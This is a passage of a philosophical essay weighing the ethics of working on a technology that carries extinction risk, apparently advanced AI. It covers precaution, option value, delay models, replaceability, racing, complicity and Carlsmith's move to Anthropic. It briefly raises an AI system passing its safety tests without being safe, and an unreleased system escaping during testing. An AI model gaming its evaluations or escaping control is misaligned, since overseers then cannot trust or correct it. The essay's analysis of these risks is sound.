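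Builders are most likely to dispute the remaining condition, that the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A homeowner pays a premium she would hardly miss to avoid a loss she could not bear. A builder who expects the technology to cure most diseases would have to give up much more. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* raises a similar difficulty for Rawls. If a life plan consists of many smaller plans that succeed or fail separately, people usually have some use for more than the minimum.

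According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, however much people want it. Extinction is a good candidate. Yet most people accept small risks of their own death for ordinary benefits, so a defender of this reading has to explain why the death of everyone cannot be weighed in a similar way. It also matters whose wishes count, because Gardiner's condition refers to the people making the decision, and in the engineer's case they are a small group who stand to gain unusually large amounts of money and prestige.

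Even if the engineer's case met all the conditions, maximin would not give her a reason to wait. Waiting three years leaves a 5% chance of extinction, so the worst outcome is extinction whether the company launches now or later. At most, the rule would support never building the technology, and even that does not guarantee survival if somebody else builds it. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel criticises Gardiner's conditions more generally. He understands them to require a precaution that certainly prevents the catastrophe and involves very little sacrifice. Almost any sensible rule would then recommend the precaution, so the conditions give no guidance when precautions require large sacrifices or are only partly effective.

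### Whether precaution defeats itself

Critics often put their main objection to the precautionary principle as a dilemma. If the principle means only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction, it is trivial, because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions. If it requires precautions against every plausible and serious hazard, it contradicts itself, because precautions can be hazardous too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this second argument against environmental regulation. In the engineer's case, building now might kill everyone, while waiting might let many millions die of diseases the technology could have cured, so a rule against doing anything seriously dangerous would forbid both.

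Neil Manson considered a version of the precautionary principle on which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require precautions. Turner and Hartzell explain that he compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelievers might suffer for ever. Critics of Pascal reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of self-interest. Similarly, banning the engineer's technology might lead to extinction, if only that technology could have stopped a later plague.

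Raising the standard of evidence deals with Manson's example but not with Sunstein's, because the harm from a precaution may be just as well supported as the harm it prevents. Other defenders hold that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. Steel replies that a government that restricts a chemical is also acting, so it is responsible for the harm its restriction causes. This reply is convincing for governments but less so for the engineer, who would impose nothing on anyone by declining to build a machine.

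Steel's own solution is to require that precautions be proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is *consistent* if the version of the principle that supports it does not also count against it. *Efficiency* means preferring the consistent precautions with smaller drawbacks. Suppose the engineer adopts the version "if there is a plausible way for an activity to kill millions, do not do it". A three-year wait is then inconsistent, since it might lead to millions of deaths. If she adopts the version "if there is a plausible way for an activity to kill everyone, postpone it until the risk is much lower", the wait is consistent, unless waiting would itself create a plausible path to extinction. Efficiency would then favour one year of research over three if one year would reduce the risk by the same amount.

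This removes the contradiction, but much now depends on how the engineer describes the harm. She needs a reason beyond consistency to treat extinction as a separate category from the deaths of millions. The loss of all later generations and the impossibility of recovery are plausible reasons, but neither shows how many ordinary deaths she should accept to reduce the chance of extinction.

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle is incoherent as a decision rule even if nobody applies it to the precautions themselves. Suppose two treatments have these results:

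| | Dies | Regains sight | Stays blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Treatment B | 2% | 90% | 8% |

Peterson's version of the principle requires a person to prefer the option that is sufficiently less likely to be fatal. If a difference of one percentage point is sufficient, the patient must choose treatment A. But many patients would reasonably accept the extra risk of death for a much better chance of seeing again. Peterson showed that nobody can both follow the principle and allow trade-offs of this kind.

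His critics replied that the proof assumes people can compare any two outcomes, and that precaution matters most when they can't. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) shows that the conflict does not depend on this assumption. It arises if the riskier option is acceptable in even one pair, as treatment B is. This is a problem for anyone who wants a strict rule that still allows exceptions in hard cases. But "incoherent" overstates the damage, since a defender can consistently refuse all such trade-offs, though this sometimes means giving very bad advice.

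Stewart also considers an approach in which people weigh gains and losses first and turn to caution only if that fails to settle the matter. Suppose a project is worth 10 if it works and −50 if it fails, while stopping is worth 0, and an engineer thinks the chance of failure is between 5% and 30%. At 5%, the project's expected value is 7, so going ahead is best. At 30%, it is −8, so stopping is best. Since each option is best on some estimate she takes seriously, she may choose the one with the less bad worst outcome, and stop. If her range were 5% to 15%, going ahead would be best throughout, and she would not need a cautious rule.

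Thalos makes a different objection in *There is no core to precaution*. She argues, using examples from navigation, that precaution consists of many separate practices, suited to different stages of dealing with a problem, and that no single rule captures them. A ship's captain, for instance, might update the charts before leaving port, slow down in fog and carry lifeboats in case everything else fails.

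Cautious rules sometimes conflict. In Hansson's example, a lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, be unnecessary or be useless. The lake's death counts as −12 and the chemical's harm to animals as −5. The worst result of adding the chemical is −17, because the lake might die anyway, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing. *Minimax regret* favours the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available choice. Adding the chemical falls short by 5 at most, but doing nothing falls short by 7 if the chemical would have worked, so minimax regret favours adding it.

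Steel replies that if nothing unites the various forms of precaution, treaties that require precaution are empty. That is a serious worry for a judge interpreting a treaty, but the engineer can accept Thalos's point without much loss. She can work out which precautions her own project calls for without knowing what they have in common with other precautions, such as lifeboats.

Sunstein still defended narrower precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. He thinks regulators should spend extra to keep their options open when harm would be irreversible. When it would be catastrophic, they should take even unlikely disasters seriously and allow a margin of safety, as people do when they insure a house. They should also count any catastrophic or irreversible harm that the precautions themselves might cause. This answers his own objection because regulators must compare the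 dangers of taking precautions with the dangers of not taking them, but they still need to know how much an open option is worth.

### What it is worth to wait and learn

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analyzed whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how valuable it will later prove to be in its wild state. Because a developer can build later but cannot restore the wilderness after building, a positive expected return is not enough to justify building now. The return must also exceed the *option value*, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known.

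This example uses the project from the previous one, with a 10% chance of failure, but starting now also brings an immediate gain of 1. The table compares the choices.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 − 50 = −49 | 5 |
| Wait, find out which it is, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | 10 | −50 | 4 |
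| Never go ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going ahead now is worth 5 and never going ahead is worth 0, but waiting is better than either if it reveals the danger in time. Waiting gives up the immediate gain of 1 but avoids a loss of 50 in the one case in ten where the project is dangerous, which is worth 5 on average. Even an imperfect test would justify waiting in this example, as long as every safe project passed it and it caught more than 20% of dangerous ones.

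Waiting has no such advantage if nobody learns anything in the meantime. A pause is worth less if the safety researchers spend it working on other products. It is pointless if the company would launch regardless of the test results, because the expected value is then 4, the same as if it had learned nothing. It is also pointless if a rival launches an equally dangerous version during the delay. And people may discover some dangers only when they build or use the technology.

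The argument for option value also assumes that waiting does little harm. In medicine, waiting may lead to a death, which is irreversible too. This does not refute the argument, but it means that the engineer cannot simply choose the reversible option, because neither option is reversible.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to technologies that spread through an economy. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. They also find that a technology that improves faster should sometimes spread more slowly. If the damage it can do is large and grows with its productivity, mistakes do more harm as the technology becomes more productive. Companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they do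 not bear all of the damage themselves.

Gradual adoption suits a technology whose dangers show up on a small scale, such as a medicine with side effects. It offers less protection against a machine that works perfectly in every trial but kills everyone when it becomes powerful enough. Small-scale use helps against that kind of danger only if it gives some warning.

### The cost of three years

Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, argues that both precaution and the lack of it have moral downsides, and that an acceptable principle has to balance them. On the earlier calculation, building now would lead to 800 million expected deaths, and waiting three years would lead to about 570 million, including up to 180 million that the technology could have prevented during the delay.

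Halving the risk saves 400 million expected lives, and each year of delay loses at most 60 million. Waiting and building now would therefore lead to about the same number of deaths if the research took 400 ÷ 60, or about 6.7, years instead of three. A year of delay saves at least as many lives as it loses if it lowers the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points, and the engineer expects a reduction of more than twice that.

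These figures are deliberately chosen to favor building now. If the technology would prevent only one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths, and the break-even delay would be about 67 years.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that research would halve the risk. If three years of research lowered it only from 10% to 9%, waiting would save 80 million expected lives but might lose 180 million. An engineer who favours delay should therefore be able to say what the researchers would do with the time and why it would help. Munthe thinks it may also be wrong in itself to decide using information that one could have improved, which would be a reason for some delay even when the expected benefit is small.

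The sum also gives every death the same weight. Most people who die during the delay would be old, whereas extinction would also kill children, so counting years of ordinary life lost would strengthen the case for waiting. It would strengthen the case less if the technology could make everyone young again, because an 80-year-old who died during the delay would also lose a long future. The sum does not distinguish between people the project kills and people it fails to save either, so anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die has a further reason to wait.

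The largest omission is future generations. If extinction would prevent the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate, halving the risk would justify a delay of about eight million years at 60 million deaths a year. A delay that long would be absurd, since humanity would face many other dangers in that time. The value of a delay would then depend on whether those dangers grew faster than the technology became safer. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying out from other causes, and the technology would remove this danger. Cutting the technology's own risk by five percentage points would then justify a delay of only about 50 years.

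*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the dangers that accumulate while humanity waits against the one-off danger of deploying advanced AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks. This is a reason not to leave the timing of deployment to builders, even if they would die with everyone else.

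### Risking extinction for wealth or for longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Using it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% growth divided by 1% risk). In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, roughly $250,000 compared with $40,000. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using AI.

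When people should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. On that assumption, people should go on for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept about a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If extra consumption loses value faster, as many economists think, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. Under either assumption, they should not start if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%. Jones says the annual risks are "completely made up", so his model can show what the answer depends on but not what it is.

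The assumptions that favour caution limit how much well-being money can provide. Under them, Jones's figures imply that even unlimited wealth would justify a single gamble with at most a 14% chance of extinction, or about 8% if the value of extra consumption falls even faster as people get richer. If the limit is 8%, the engineer could not justify her project's 10% risk by promising to make people rich.

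Jones finds an exception for technologies that help people live longer. The value of an extra year of life does not fall the way the value of a second car does, so large reductions in ordinary mortality can outweigh a large risk of extinction. The engineer's technology is supposed to save lives, which gives her a better argument than a company that promises only growth, but she also needs evidence about how many lives it would save and how soon.

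### Bostrom's argument for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the argument from longer lives further than Jones does. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes people now have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so that they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

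This figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it does not justify accepting a 97% risk when waiting would reduce it. Bostrom uses a second model to find the best time to launch. In it, the risk falls steadily as safety research advances, while people continue to die of other causes. The best delay is usually no more than a few years. Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is very high and research reduces it at a moderate pace, because very fast progress would soon finish the work and very slow progress would make waiting of little use.

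Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of only about three months with the engineer's figures, a risk that starts at 10% and halves every three years. This seems to contradict the earlier sum, in which waiting three years clearly saved lives. The difference comes mainly from his assumption about mortality. To match an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, or about 200 million people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 62 million a year. The higher rate may be reasonable over several decades, as today's population grows old, but over the first few years it more than triples the deaths expected during a delay. With the current death rate, the same formula gives a best delay of more than five years.

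In Bostrom's analysis, the best delay is longer if people value their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future, and shorter if society gives priority to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. He restricts the analysis to people already alive and says that it does not by itself support any particular policy. In a 2003 essay, he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

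In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks this restriction is no excuse, because policymakers may act on the paper before anyone has written the missing part. He also objects that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people without considering what they want. He believes most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, though the polls on slowing AI development make it a reasonable one. Finally, he complains that the paper does not mention consent, which is where the comparison with surgery is weakest.

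Bostrom's advice on when to pause would be useful even to someone who rejects his figures. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a company has built a system and before it releases it, because researchers can then test the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. A pause at that point should achieve more than an equally long pause earlier, so he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This assumes that the company can control an unreleased system. If the system could escape or cause harm during testing, the dangerous moment would come before the pause began.

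Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Less careful developers might carry on, and faster computers might make progress more sudden when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because this needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead in AI at a few months at most, and the engineer's safety research would take three years.

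## Working out your own part in it

The engineer can decide only whether to keep working at her company, not how long it waits. She may doubt that even this decision matters, because she is one of 1,000 staff and the company would advertise her job the day after she resigned. People in her position often confuse the excuse that their contribution is too small to count with the excuse that somebody else would make it if they did not. The two need separate answers, because how easily an engineer could be replaced does not determine how much she contributes.

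### George and the keener chemist

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known case about replaceable work, which God and the Good Life's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* retells. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he cannot find a job, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says that he opposes chemical weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

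A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected to how utilitarians reach this answer. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which he called *negative responsibility*. George's opposition to such weapons then becomes one preference to add up with everyone else's. *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* (Hauptli, 2013) quotes Williams's complaint that this turns a person into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available outcome. He called it an attack on George's *integrity*, meaning wholeness, the connection between what a person does and what he cares about most.

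The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) warns against reading George's case as a simple counterexample to utilitarianism. Williams paired it with the case of Jim, a visitor to a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain will free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. He objected to utilitarians finding the answer obvious, and argued that adding up outcomes leaves out something that anyone in Jim's or George's place would have to think about.

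Integrity does not require every engineer to leave, though. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, accepts for the sake of argument that George has a strong reason to refuse, but points out that Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research. In doing so, Engels acted on his deepest beliefs. Similarly, an engineer who cares most about preventing a catastrophe might have to work where it could start, while one who has resolved never to help build the technology would have to leave. Integrity gives each of them a reason, but neither reason depends on what would happen to everyone else.

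### When somebody else would do the job

*Replaceability* is the extent to which somebody else would do the same work if a given person did not. MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, an aid worker who saves ten lives a week. If the charity would otherwise have hired someone who saved nine, Sophie saves only one additional life a week by taking the job. He counts harm the same way. If Sophie becomes an engineer at an oil company and causes no more pollution than the person hired in her place would have, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than someone else would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

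The British philosopher Jonathan Glover had examined the same excuse in a 1975 essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He noticed that it seems to excuse almost anything, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. MacAskill excludes "reprehensible" careers such as these, partly because the moral reasons against them are much stronger and partly because a decent person could hardly bear to do them. It is unclear whether the engineer's work should be excluded too. Her machine isn't meant to kill people, as a gas chamber is, but it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, which is not true of any single oil company.

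Glover's own answer was to look for side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do something useful instead, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their research is useful. His refusal may also make such work a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, years of pretending may make him less honest elsewhere in his life. Glover admitted that side effects will not always be a reason to refuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might have more reason to accept.

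People should also check whether the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is true. If ten engineers resign and the company fills eight of the posts, each resignation has reduced its staff by a fifth of an engineer on average. The new recruits may have come from an equally dangerous rival, which now has to replace them. And a researcher with an idea that nobody else is pursuing may have no replacement. Anyone who relies on the excuse must also apply it to the good she does. If the company could have hired someone almost as capable, a safety researcher can take credit only for the difference between her work and what that person would have done.

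### A bean from every bowl

The excuse about size fails instead because harms too small to notice can add up, as Glover illustrated with a story. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's meal. The next week, the bandits have scruples about stealing. Each bowl contains 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go hungry again, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the English text quoted by Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

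Glover's *principle of divisibility* holds that a harm too small to notice counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. In his example, each bandit takes one bean from each of 100 villagers, so each has stolen 100 beans, a whole lunch. The principle covers only harms that come in degrees. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that an election has a sharp boundary between winning and losing, so a vote that does not affect the result contributes no fraction of a victory.

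Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, made the same point with torturers. At first, each of 1,000 torturers has his own victim and turns a switch 1,000 times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they take the victim from mild to severe pain. Then the torturers reorganise, and each presses a button that turns the switch once for all 1,000 victims. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought each torturer still acts just as wrongly, and he offered two explanations. One is that each adds a tiny amount of pain to 1,000 people, which is a great deal in total. The other is that each knowingly belongs to a group that together causes great suffering.

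To test these explanations, Parfit imagined that only one torturer turns up for work and finds the victims already in pain from natural causes. If he presses the button, he adds as much pain as he did before, but he is no longer part of a group. Parfit was inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly, which favours the explanation based on total pain, but he recommended the one based on groups because fewer people would dispute it. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) abandoned the appeal to groups and said that "the mistake was mine".

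McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, agrees that it does not matter whether other people or natural causes produce the rest of the pain. But he thinks the total pain each torturer causes does not fully explain how wrong their acts are. He imagines 1,000 people who each give a barely noticeable shock to a separate group of 1,000 victims, so that a million people feel a slight annoyance. Each causes as much total pain as one of the torturers, but does something less seriously wrong because nobody ends up in agony. McMahan concludes that the wrongness of a small contribution depends partly on how much harm each victim suffers in total. On that view, a small contribution to killing everyone would be very seriously wrong.

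Tiny harms like these also occur outside thought experiments. Shrader-Frechette (1987) noted that the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak did slight, supposedly imperceptible harm to many people besides those they killed or made ill. She accepted Parfit's conclusion but not his arguments for it.

None of this answers the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. If every bandit who stayed at home would have sent his cousin instead, staying at home would not have saved any beans. Parfit discusses a similar case about benefits, in which a thousand people have each poured a pint of water into a cart for wounded men and filled it. Someone who arrives with another pint has no reason to add it, because a pint would simply run down the drain. Similarly, someone may have no reason to join a safety team that already produces more warnings than the managers are willing to read.

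### Small chances of a large difference

Unlike hunger, extinction either happens or it doesn't. The engineer's work will almost certainly make no difference to whether it happens, but her work has a small chance of deciding this. In 2011 the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that many acts that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. In his example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens after every 25th sale. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so on average her purchase causes the death of one chicken.

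Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replied that the chance of making a difference is often much smaller than such averages suggest. Supply chains have buffers, because shops throw away unsold meat and wholesalers hold reserves. If a customer knows this and her chance of triggering an order is really 1 in 10,000, her purchase leads to only 0.0025 chicken deaths on average. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses a further doubt, raised by the philosopher Julia Nefsky, that in some cases a person has a chance of making only a tiny difference. If no single turn of the torturers' switch takes a victim across a threshold, there is no large harm to multiply by the small chance.

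*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) answers that these arguments apply to groups as well as individuals. If a buffer is so large that even all the people willing to change their behaviour could not exhaust it, the group has no more reason to change than each member does. So the arguments do not show that people who each consider their own effects will do badly as a group.

Engineering projects have buffers too. If the engineer finishes her part a day earlier, the launch will come a day sooner if everyone is waiting for her, but no sooner if the other teams won't need her part for another two weeks. So she should use what she knows about the schedule instead of dividing the project's effects by 1,000. But she should not round a small chance down to zero. In an example of Parfit's, each of the many components in a nuclear reactor has a one in a million chance per day of failing in a way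 that causes a catastrophe. Engineers who ignored every risk that small could miss a serious danger, because the risks add up.

### The engineer's sum

Suppose the engineer works on safety and lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, whereas her replacement would lower it by 0.002. Her taking the job therefore cuts the risk by an extra 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people at risk, that saves 80,000 expected lives, far more than a doctor could hope to save in a career. If she instead raises the risk by the same amount, she causes 80,000 expected deaths.

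So her effect is large enough to matter, but it is hard to know whether it raises or lowers the risk. Safety work can raise the risk if it trains a dangerous system to pass its tests without making it safe. It can reassure managers or regulators who ought to be worried. It can also make the product more reliable and so more profitable, which attracts money and brings the launch closer.

Her work could lose more lives than it saves just by bringing the launch forward. On the earlier figures, three years of research would save 400 million expected lives by halving the risk, or about 365,000 a day. Launching a day earlier would save at most 164,000 people who would otherwise die of other causes. Shortening the research by a day would therefore mean a net loss of at least 200,000 expected lives. If her work brought the launch forward by ten hours, that would cancel out the 80,000 she saves.

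If she is 60% sure that her work lowers the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, and thinks it otherwise raises the risk by the same amount, her work saves 16,000 lives in expectation. If the possible harm is three times as large as the possible benefit, she needs to be more than 75% sure that her work helps. Someone who enjoys her job and needs the salary may find it hard to tell 60% from 40%. She can at least look for evidence that does not depend on her opinion of her own work, such as whether the company has ever delayed a launch because of something the safety team found, and whether it publishes safety results that its rivals could use. If it has done neither, she should be much less confident that her work helps.

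### The argument for racing

An engineer whose work makes the system more powerful needs another argument. The usual one is that a careful company should build the technology first because otherwise a careless one will. This assumes that somebody will build it whatever the careful company does, and that the careless company's version would be more dangerous. It also assumes that coming first makes the world safer, that joining the race won't make everyone hurry so much that the benefit disappears, and that an agreement to stop is unrealistic.

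Suppose the careless company's version has a 20% chance of killing everyone and the careful company's has a 10% chance. If the careful company joins the race, it has an even chance of winning, but the competition makes the careless company hurry, which raises the risk from its version to 25%. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 25%, or 17.5%, so racing is better than staying out. But if the careful company also hurries and the risk from its version rises to 15%, the overall risk is 20%, the same as if it had stayed out.

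Coming first reduces the risk only if it also stops the careless company or makes its version safer. If the careful company launches first and the careless one still launches a version with a 20% risk of extinction a year later, humanity has to survive both. The total risk of extinction is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, which is higher than if the careful company had never taken part.

Sometimes nobody else is about to build the technology. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near making one, but work at Los Alamos went on.

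A more general difficulty is that every competitor can use the argument at the same time. Suppose companies A and B each put the risk of extinction at 10% from their own version and 20% from the other's. Both also believe that waiting together for three years would lower the risk to 5%. The table shows the risks as A sees them, and B sees the same figures with the names swapped.

| | B waits | B races |
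|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5% | 20% |
| A races | 10% | 17.5% |

If A expects B to wait, it should wait too, but if it expects B to race, it should race. B reasons the same way, so both may end up racing at a risk of 17.5% when both would prefer to wait at 5%. They cannot both be the more careful company, but they can make an agreement without settling which of them is mistaken, as long as each trusts the other to keep it. Profit makes this harder. If A would accept five more percentage points of risk in return for the winner's profits, it will race even if B waits. If B would do the same, they are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both waited.

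Some people reject the argument whatever the figures. They think that if several people are planning to murder a man, it is wrong to join them even if you are a worse shot and would make him more likely to survive. A careful builder might reply that he is more like Jim in Williams's story, who can save nineteen people by killing one whom the captain would have shot anyway. But the villagers in that story beg Jim to accept the captain's offer, whereas most Americans polled about AI want companies to slow down or stop.

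### When the most optimistic builder decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the *unilateralist's curse*, which can arise even when nobody is competing and everyone wants what is best for humanity. Several parties can each take a step that will affect everyone, such as releasing a technology, and each estimates whether it would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the step goes ahead as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile. The most optimistic party decides for the rest, and it is also the party most likely to have overestimated the step's value.

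The danger grows with the number of parties. Suppose releasing a system would be a mistake, and each company able to release it has an independent 20% chance of judging it safe enough. With one company, the chance of a wrongful release is 20%. With three it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and with ten it is about 89%, even though no company has become more careless.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that parties in this position should give some weight to what the others think. They could share their evidence before anyone acts, or agree to follow the majority. If they cannot communicate, a company that alone wants to go ahead should ask why the others have held back. Their inaction is a reason for doubt if they looked at similar evidence and decided to wait, but not if they haven't managed to build the system.

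Deferring to others can also be a mistake, since a lone optimist is sometimes right. If any one party can block the step, the curse works in reverse and the most pessimistic party decides, as would happen if every person on Earth had a veto. An engineer can't change either arrangement, but her choice of employer has some effect, and if she moves to whichever company is most confident that its system is safe, she is helping the one most likely to be wrong.

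### Taking part without making a difference

The reasoning so far has depended on what difference the engineer makes. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people can be accountable for a wrong even if their own actions made no difference to it. He discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed about 25,000 people. The firestorm was already burning when many crews dropped their bombs, so a typical airman could truthfully say that the city would have burned without him. Kutz held the airmen accountable anyway, because each had intended to do his part in what they were doing together. On this view, *complicity* means sharing responsibility for a wrong by joining in it.

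Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that participation cannot be the whole explanation in cases where many people together do harm. She is criticizing a later theory by Wieland and van Oeveren, but her point also bears on Kutz's. She thinks philosophers must show how one person's act can matter to the outcome before they add other moral considerations. This is a good objection if the engineer wants to know how to prevent a catastrophe, because declining to take part may prevent nothing. It is less convincing against Kutz's account of responsibility, because an airman who refused to fly to Dresden would not have helped to burn the city, even though his refusal would have saved nobody.

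The physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). A contributor's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, whether she acted freely, and whether she knew what she was contributing to. It also depends on how central her contribution was, whether she could have reversed it, and how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. A contribution can count as complicity if it might have been essential, even if the wrongdoers turned out not to need it.

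Lepora and Goodin discuss the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Many of the killers had fled there and controlled the camps, so aid workers who fed the refugees also fed and strengthened the killers. Some aid workers left, while others stayed because innocent people would have died without them. Lepora and Goodin think such help can be complicit and still be the right thing to do.

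Safety staff at a reckless project may be complicit in it, even though they are trying to prevent a disaster. They share the project's purpose less than most of their colleagues do, but their contribution may be more central, since a company can launch with one fewer programmer but may be unable to launch without a safety report. Their complicity depends largely on what they can do with their findings. A tester who can stop a launch, and has done so, is more like an inspector than a participant. But if everyone knows that the report will end in approval, the tester who writes it is helping the company launch.

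All this assumes that the project is wrong. If it is permissible, neither the canteen cook nor the chief scientist is complicit in any wrong. If it is wrong, a safety researcher who knows what she is working on is complicit to some degree, but she may still be justified in staying if she makes a catastrophe less likely. Complicity is also one approach to the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for something to which many people each contributed slightly.

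### Joe Carlsmith joins Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith has been unusually open about a decision of this kind. He spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, mostly studying the risks of AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a double-digit probability that this kind of technology will destroy humanity's entire future. He adds that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in this, and that everyone who works there should face that.

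Carlsmith does not think that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of building it. He thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be better even for someone who is entirely selfish. In his view, only the possibility that someone else will build it anyway could justify the attempt, and people can abuse that argument, for instance if they just want to be "part of the action". He would prefer governments and companies to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until researchers understand far better how to do so safely.

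He still does not think Anthropic should shut down on its own. In a footnote he considers the argument that AI companies are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, so each should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow. He replies that some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, and that Anthropic's restraint would not influence them. This is a fair reply about those competitors, but restraint might still influence others. A company in B's position in the table would wait if it could trust A.

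Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. The AI industry seems worse to him without Anthropic, but he notes that the comparison also has to account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He does not think his decision depends on Anthropic's overall effect, because a job can do good even at a harmful institution. He explains in a footnote that an employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever her institution does, so working for a harmful one normally does harm. Someone whose own work counters that harm can be an exception.

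Carlsmith does not try to settle whether such work is permissible even if it has good consequences. He relies instead on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to do safety work at AI companies. One of them is Evan Hubinger, who has since put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This reliance on intuition is the weakest part of Carlsmith's case, because whether people like Hubinger should work there is the question at issue. Schindler's example gives the intuition some support, since hardly anyone thinks he should have given up his factories. But unlike Schindler, safety researchers can't count the people they may have saved.

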